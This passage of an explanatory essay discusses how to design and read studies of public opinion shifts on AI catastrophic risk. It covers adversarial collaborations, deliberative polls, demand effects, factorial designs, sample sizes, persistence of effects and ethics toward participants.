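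### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may be too short for people to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people discuss AI risk for eight weeks. Half were sceptical about catastrophic risk and half were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and the other participants were experts in relevant fields. Everyone read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the work together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

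At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent. By the end this was 0.12 per cent. The concerned group went from 25 to 20 per cent. (The institute counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.)

The sceptics barely moved in percentage points. Measured in odds, the two groups' changes were more similar in proportion, with the sceptics' odds rising by about a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' before the project and about 208 times afterwards, so the groups converged somewhat but remained far from agreement. The arguments may not have caused this convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the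 release of GPT-4.

Such informed people probably moved so little more because they disagreed about how to reason than because they misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime unlikely, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting, so hearing another one gives them little reason to change their minds, even if they understand it well.

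They also disagreed about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a very large fall in population or human wellbeing, the median estimates were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. The participants found few events before 2030 that would settle their argument about this century. One of their best questions, whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without human help, was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. If several years of evidence would change so little, it isn't surprising that eight weeks of discussion did not change more.

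The design also made people less likely to change their minds. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and many already knew the main arguments, like the people at Harvard who had heard "a great deal". In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent that nobody had, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. One wrote that each theory had "evolved a bit".

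Sceptics and concerned participants agreed more than their estimates suggest. Several sceptics considered a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a high risk, and one thought it should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

### A debate about genetically modified crops

The closest earlier case of a government asking the public to debate a new technology is GM Nation?, a British debate on genetically modified (GM) crops held in the summer of 2003. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the debate began with six regional events and spread to between 400 and 700 local meetings. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers concluded that the public was uneasy about GM and did not want the crops grown commercially any time soon.

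Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became. This alone is weak evidence that engagement hardened their attitudes, because people who strongly oppose a technology are more likely to read about it and go to meetings.

The organisers had anticipated part of this problem and set up ten "narrow but deep" discussion groups, which excluded anyone with much knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. The groups met twice, two weeks apart, and participants engaged with the subject in between. *Qualitative research on a series of reconvened group discussions*, a report by Corr Willbourn, recorded the results. Because the same people came back, the researchers could watch opinions develop instead of comparing enthusiasts with everyone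 else.

Opinions in these groups hardened in both directions, as participants became more convinced of some benefits, particularly in medicine, and more concerned about the risks. By the second meeting they were almost totally uncertain about the long-term health effects. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the people in the open debate wanted none grown in Britain under any circumstances.

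Group polarisation could explain the growing concern, since the groups were probably uneasy to begin with, but it doesn't explain the growing belief in medical benefits well. Learning about both sides explains both changes. But there were ten groups and no comparison group, and the published descriptions don't give the number of participants who changed their views. Participants also had two weeks to follow the news and talk to their families, so the discussions may not have caused the changes.

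The organisers first presented the ten groups as a check that the open meetings represented the wider public. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The organisers then played down the claim and emphasised what the groups could show about how opinions develop, which was a better use of them.

A team evaluating the debate commissioned the polling company MORI to survey the public. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes interviews with 1,363 people in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003. Eighty-five per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, yet 45 per cent agreed GM crops could benefit consumers. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts overall opposition to GM food at 36 per cent. The survey question differed from the one on the feedback forms, but the evaluators concluded that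 outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. Public meetings on AI risk would probably exaggerate opinion in the same way, because they would attract people with strong views.

### How much of the change comes from talking?

Deliberative Polls address the GM organisers' main difficulty by inviting a random sample. In October 2023, James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held one on generative AI with Meta. 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in small online groups to discuss how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. Majorities in all four countries thought AI's effects had been positive, and accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. The discussions were about products a company already sold, so they are a poor guide to what people would conclude after discussing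 extinction. Meta also had an obvious interest in the subject.

The best evidence that such events can prevent polarisation comes from other topics. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters in Texas for a weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive issues, and surveyed a control group that stayed at home. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to return fell from about 80 to 40 per cent. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Participants received balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated and politically mixed groups, filled in questionnaires privately, and did not have to reach a joint verdict. Any of these features may explain why they did not polarise like the groups in Colorado.

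Comparing participants with a control group that stays at home measures the effect of the whole event, including the reading, not just the discussion. In a 2003 study of a citizens' jury, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors changed their attitudes more while gathering information and thinking about it than during the formal discussion.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages in a larger experiment, with 1,173 Americans in 391 text discussion groups of three. Each group discussed one policy: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Everyone read a neutral briefing and gave an opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that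 asked about their reasoning without taking a side, others wrote down their thoughts, and the control group watched an irrelevant video. Everyone then gave their opinion again before the discussion and a third time after it.

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their answer before discussing | Fall in the gap between a group's most extreme members |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.37 points |
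| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.45 points |
| Talking to the chatbot | 30.1% | 0.56 points |

On average, discussion brought a group's most extreme members about half a point closer together. Two people who began four points apart would typically still be about three and a half points apart, far from the unanimity that critics of focus groups fear. Conformity may have been weak because the participants were anonymous and typing, and it could be stronger among eight people who can see each other's faces. The gap shrank by 0.19 points more after the chatbot conversation, but this is weak evidence that reflection helps people agree. Judging by the p-value of 0.008 for the control group's 0.37-point fall, the margin of error on that difference is about twice the difference itself.

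The extremes drew together, and average opinion also shifted. Across the three conditions, it moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the work requirements, but it hardly moved on broadcasting.

The control group also shows roughly how much people's answers vary without discussion. More than one in six gave a different answer after watching an irrelevant video for seven minutes. The average change, in either direction, was 0.24 points, compared with 0.70 during the discussion. Discussion therefore seems to have had a real effect, although perhaps a third of the movement would have happened anyway.

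People's answers shifted by almost the same amount from first to last whether they had spent the time before the discussion reflecting with a chatbot (0.73 points), writing (0.76) or watching a video (0.79). Those who used the chatbot made more of that shift before the discussion and less during it. Participants in a focus group on AI may likewise change their minds before anyone speaks if they have a few quiet minutes after the scripts.

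## How can the design of a study create or hide a shift?

In the experiment with text discussion groups, more than one in six people gave a different answer after watching an irrelevant video. A study of AI risk can likewise record a shift that no argument caused, or miss a shift that did occur. Many of these errors have a predictable direction, so a reader who knows how the researchers ran a study can often tell whether its result is too high or too low.

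### What can create a shift

People who are asked the same question before and after hearing a careful argument for worrying about AI can guess that the researchers hope their answers will change. If they give the answers they think the researchers want, this demand effect exaggerates the shift in that direction.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much online respondents change their answers to please researchers. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article stressed the group's right to free speech. Respondents who knew that this emphasis was supposed to make them more tolerant did not react to it more strongly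 than those who did not know. The other experiments gave much the same result. Even offering people 25 cents to confirm the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence from economics and also conclude that the problem is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

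Focus groups are probably more vulnerable to demand effects than online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, and nobody is present to give them in an online survey. A focus group moderator can give many such cues by nodding at one answer and frowning at another. Many online respondents also could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. A post on a statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays a researcher's objection that demand effects look small in surveys only because respondents are inattentive. People who have spent an hour discussing AI with a moderator and seven strangers are much more likely to have noticed what the study is about.

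Researchers can deliberately create experimenter demand, the pressure to give the answers they seem to want, and measure its effect, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) propose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. A moderator could tell half the groups that the researchers expect people to become more worried, and the other half that they expect people to become less worried. If worry rose by 12 points in the first set and 6 in the second, the shift without this pressure would probably lie between the two. This method doubles the number of groups, and every participant hears a prediction. Collecting answers anonymously and keeping the moderator from seeing them is cheaper, though participants may still guess what the researchers want.

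A moderator who cares about the outcome can do more damage. In 1929 the sociologist Stuart Rice described a survey of homeless men in New York in which different interviewers asked why the men were destitute. A supporter of Prohibition blamed drink in 62 per cent of his cases, while a socialist blamed it in only 22 per cent and pointed to economic conditions far more often. Such a difference can arise even when both interviewers are honest. A moderator who believes AI is dangerous may say "tell me more" to a frightened participant and move on from one who calls the danger hype, and both the discussion and the written summary will then lean towards the moderator's view.

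Sponsors can also affect who takes part. For *Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias*, researchers mailed a questionnaire to people whose support for the March of Dimes, an American charity, they already knew. Some copies named the charity as the sponsor and others the University of Michigan. The charity's supporters were more likely to reply in both cases, but the results were more skewed when the charity was named. An invitation from an AI safety group would probably attract people who are already worried about AI. The sponsor's name may matter less once people have agreed to answer. *Should we worry about sponsorship-induced bias in online political science surveys?* (2019) found no evidence that naming a university or a marketing firm changed the quality of responses, though neither has as obvious a stake in the answers as a campaign group would.

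Sponsors also choose the questions and the headline. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways and found between 59 and 78 per cent support. Its report opens with the comparison that produced 78. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the answers were similar. This suggests that the institute's choice of respondents did not distort the results much, but it doesn't test whether the questions were slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

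The best protection against bias is a moderator who has no position on AI and works from a guide that someone on each side has approved. Researchers can also withhold the sponsor's name until the debriefing and publish every script and question. But outside moderators cost money and may know too little about AI to notice when a participant has misunderstood a script.

Opinion will tend to move towards the side with the better-written script, as Chong and Druckman's experiments suggest. The weak optimistic script in the Engagious sessions probably made the case for safety rules look more persuasive than it would have against a good opponent. Advocates of each view should therefore write their own side's script. Ratings are a poor check of a script's strength, as the argument about music showed, so researchers would do better to test each script alone against a control group, which could take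 thousands of people. They would still have to decide what a fair match is, because if the evidence favours one side, two equally persuasive scripts would hide that from the participants.

The order of the scripts can matter too, usually because people remember the last one best. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had students follow an edited court case in which each side presented its arguments in a block. The second side had an advantage when students heard it a week after the first and gave their verdict immediately. The first side had an advantage when students heard both sides back to back and gave their verdict a week later. Order made little difference when there was no delay, which is the condition closest to a focus group. The last speaker's advantage may therefore be small in a single session, but researchers can't count on that.

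Suppose worry rises by 10 points when groups hear the case for worry last, and falls by 2 when they hear it first. The average, a rise of 4 points, is the better estimate of what both cases do together, and whichever side goes last shifts the result 6 points in its favor. A researcher who used only one order would have reported a rise of 10 points or a fall of 2. Reversing the order in half the groups removes this bias from the average, but leaves only half as many people in each version.

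### What can hide a shift

When nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, even a strong argument can barely raise agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 per cent of voters favoured an off switch for powerful AI. An argument that won over one in ten of the rest would raise support by only 1.4 points. On a question that divides people evenly, the same success rate would raise support by 5 points. This limit, called a ceiling effect, makes arguments for worrying about AI look weaker than they are, while arguments against still have plenty of room to lower agreement.

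Researchers can avoid the ceiling by asking a harder question, such as how long a delay in new medicines people would accept in return for safety tests. They can also recruit people who are less worried to begin with, such as younger voters. Among those aged 18 to 34, 41 per cent told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But the results would apply only to younger people. If researchers instead choose individuals because they gave a low answer, they need a control group that started equally low, because extreme answers drift towards the middle anyway.

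Researchers need to ask people's opinions before presenting the arguments to see who moved, but doing so can make the shift look smaller. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered only afterwards or both before and after. The estimated effects were about 20 per cent smaller when people answered twice, and putting more questions between the two answers did not reduce this difference. One possible reason is that people like to be consistent. The difference was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, although the researchers warn that this comparison isn't conclusive. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because it roughly halves the random error.

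A coarse answer scale can also hide movement. A woman whose worry rises from 6 to 9 out of 10 will tick "worried" both times if the only alternative is "not worried". In three of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, 19 per cent of the people who gave the same answer twice said their opinion had changed. Some had probably misremembered, but others may have moved too little to reach the next option. A scale from 0 to 10 picks up smaller movements, but it also picks up more random ones, as the sliders in the AI Impacts polls did, so a control group is more necessary.

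The net shift also hides movements in opposite directions. An endorsement from Elon Musk, for instance, might make his admirers more worried about AI and his critics less so. In 21 Deliberative Polls in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, individuals' answers moved by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average answer to a question typically moved by only 0.09. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how people take up arguments in deliberation, warns that standard measures of polarisation may miss complex changes of this kind. Researchers should report the gross shift and decide before the session which subgroups to compare. However, each subgroup will be smaller than the whole sample, and some individual movement will be noise.

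A dominant speaker can hide a shift by talking the others out of it, or create one by talking them into it. For example, five people may be more worried after the scripts, until a confident engineer says that anyone who understands software knows this is nonsense. Some of the five may then change their answers back, and others may stop giving their reasons. This doesn't always happen. In the same 21 Deliberative Polls, groups moved towards the starting views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time. But the organisers discouraged shows of hands and collected answers privately, and participants had much longer than an hour or two. Focus group moderators can collect private answers first and also give everyone a turn before opening up the discussion. Giving eight people a turn takes up a good part of the session, so it often means running smaller groups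 and more of them.

### Why the endorsement can't simply come last

Presenting the arguments, asking people what they think, revealing who holds each view and asking again may seem a natural design, but it can make an endorsement look more influential than it is. In an invented session, the share of participants worried about a catastrophe is 40 per cent at the start, 48 per cent after they hear the case for worry and 55 per cent after they learn that a famous scientist shares that worry. The scientist's endorsement may not explain all of the last seven points.

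The scientist's endorsement may not have caused the seven-point rise. By then, participants have answered the same question three times, and may be giving a different answer because they are bored or tired, or because they think the researcher wants one. An argument can also take a while to sink in, so some of the rise may be a late reaction to the script. Even if the endorsement did cause the whole rise, the researcher would know only how it affects people who have just heard the arguments, which most people who see a scientist's name in a headline have not.

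Randomly assigning people to four groups solves this problem. One group reads the arguments, one reads the endorsement, one reads both, and one reads neither. Anyone not given a message reads an irrelevant text of the same length instead, so that everyone spends the same time and answers the same number of questions.

The table gives invented results for the share of people who end up worried about a catastrophe.

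| | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| **No arguments** | 40% | 43% |
| **Arguments** | 48% | 58% |

Simple subtraction then isolates each effect:

- The arguments alone add 48 − 40 = 8 points.
- The endorsement alone adds 43 − 40 = 3 points.
- For people who read the arguments, the endorsement adds 58 − 48 = 10 points.
- The endorsement is therefore worth 10 − 3 = 7 points more with the arguments than without them.

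If answering repeatedly makes everyone 2 points more worried, all four figures go up by 2 and the differences between them stay the same. The last of the four results, which statisticians call an interaction, could mean that people take an argument more seriously when they know a scientist believes it. The opposite pattern is just as possible. If the endorsement had affected only people who had read no arguments, it would look more like a substitute for reasons.

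The same design could resolve the main doubt about the Engagious sessions, where the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face hack. One group would read the warnings, a second would read about the hack, a third would read both, and a fourth would read neither. The rest of the script would stay the same.

Including both sides of the debate makes the design much larger. If people can hear the arguments for worry, the arguments against, both or neither, and the same four options apply to endorsements, there are 16 combinations.

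### How many people it takes

Suppose that 50 per cent of people are worried without a message and 55 per cent with it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, which they call 80 per cent power, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each of the two groups is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

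The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting half the difference takes about four times as many people.

The four-group design therefore needs about 6,240 people to compare any two groups this precisely. Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the random error of all four groups. With 1,560 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the invented interaction of 7 points runs from about 2 to 12. With 200 in each, it would run from about −7 to 21, and the researcher could not tell whether the endorsement strengthened or weakened the arguments. The design with 16 combinations would need almost 25,000 people to have 1,560 in each group.

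Shifts are harder to detect when support is already high. Detecting the rise from 86 to 87.4 per cent in support for an off switch would take about 9,200 people per group. Asking people the same question before they see a message makes a shift easier to detect. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments that gave different people different messages, this typically cut the random error by about 41 per cent, but also shrank the effect by about 21 per cent. If the same happened in a study of AI risk, it would need about 870 people per group instead of 1,560. The saving might be smaller for a yes-or-no question, because those experiments used ratings.

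Even 870 people, enough for only one side of the comparison, would fill more than 100 focus groups of eight. More would be needed because people in the same group are likely to answer alike. With 16 people on each side, a study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 points.

Merton's division of labour, in which focus groups find hypotheses and survey experiments test them, therefore suits research on AI risk too. Eight groups might be enough to discover that conservatives distrust AI executives, or that parents find the phrase "loss of control" puzzling. Researchers can then rewrite the messages and randomly assign them to a few thousand people. Collecting spoken answers, as Slingshot Strategies did, could preserve some of the detail at that scale.

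### Does the shift last?

Most studies of messages about AI measure opinion within minutes of showing people the message and don't measure it again. Research on other subjects suggests that much of the shift they find would fade, though how fast depends on the message.

The effects of television advertising fade quickly. In 2006, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomise where and when some of its advertisements ran. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within a week. The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that about half the immediate effect of newspaper opinion articles remained after ten days, and that it had shrunk little more by day 30. The effects of conversation may last longer still. In 2016, David Broockman and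 Joshua Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

A focus group includes both arguments and conversation, so some of its effect could plausibly last for weeks. The effect of an endorsement may fade sooner, since the students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment no longer favoured the trusted sources after four weeks. But people outside a study may hear the same warning many times, and each repetition could renew its effect.

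A follow-up needs more people because the remaining effect is smaller. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 385 people per group. If half of that rise remains, detecting it takes 1,560 per group, and if three in ten people don't come back, the study has to start with about 2,230 per group. Those who return may also differ from those who don't. According to research cited in *the presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error*, people interested in a topic are probably more willing to answer a survey about it and likely to answer differently, though only one of several experiments that varied a survey's apparent topic found a significant effect. A follow-up on AI could lose the people who found the session dull and so overstate how long the worry lasted.

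People in small groups seem willing to return. Center Forward, an American political organisation, studied the same voters before and after the 2024 election, and 36 of the 38 participants in its *Voter Research Journals Phase 4* (2025) had taken part in earlier rounds. A researcher could ask a focus group the same questions a month later and find out which arguments people remember and whether they have repeated them to anyone. Without a control group, though, the news might explain any change in their answers.

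### What researchers owe the participants

A session on AI risk may be the first time some participants hear a scientist say their children might not grow up. Most probably won't dwell on it, but researchers can't tell in advance who will. A script about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could also hurt someone who has lost a relative to suicide. Researchers should warn participants about upsetting material before they agree to come, and let them leave without losing their payment. Afterwards the moderator should stay to talk to anyone who is shaken, and give everyone a way to get in touch later.

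Warning people that the subject is human extinction may change who comes and how they answer the baseline questions. The invitation can instead mention disturbing predictions about technology, and the moderator can give the details after those questions but before the scripts, while people can still decline. Researchers sometimes use a false cover story to prevent demand effects. This deception may often be unnecessary online, because telling respondents the true hypothesis made no difference in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys.

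If researchers invent something, telling participants afterwards may not undo its effect. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had people try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after learning that the scores were false, people who had received high ones still thought they were better at the task. The belief largely disappeared only when the researchers also explained that such impressions tend to persist. A moderator who has read out an invented warning from a scientist should therefore tell participants both that it was made up and that the impression it left may persist.

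It is better not to invent quotations at all. Researchers can still show people the same words under different names by using a statement that several people signed. Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in 2023, so a researcher can show everyone that sentence and randomly choose which signatory to name. The researcher should also give the date, since signatories may have changed their minds.

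Participants should know what the findings are for. Someone who agrees to help with research may not want to help write a campaign advertisement for or against safety rules. Consent forms should mention any such use, and organisers should not pass on contact details to campaigners. People also speak more freely if strangers can't identify them. Kurtzleben and Lopez (2026), in *The complexities of covering swing voters and what they teach us*, explain that NPR's participants take part on the condition that nobody publishes their surnames. An organisation that publishes its results should include the messages that failed, because otherwise the public and the organisation's opponents will see only the evidence that suits the organisation.

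### A checklist for published studies

- **Funding:** Who paid, who moderated, and did either want a particular answer?
- **Participants:** How did the organisers find them, and did they know the subject before they agreed to come? The audience at Harvard had chosen to hear a talk about extinction.
- **Baseline:** Did people answer the same question privately before hearing anything, and how many already agreed?
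- **Comparison:** Was there a randomly assigned control group?
- **The two cases:** Did supporters of each view write or approve its script, and did the order vary?
- **Endorsements:** Did some people get the endorsement without the arguments, and others the arguments without the endorsement?
- **Movement:** How many people moved in each direction, and how wide is the margin of error?
- **Discussion:** Did people give their final answers before or after hearing what the others thought?
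- **Persistence:** Did anyone ask again weeks later, and how many people replied?
- **Openness:** Can readers see the full scripts, the questions and the messages that did not work?
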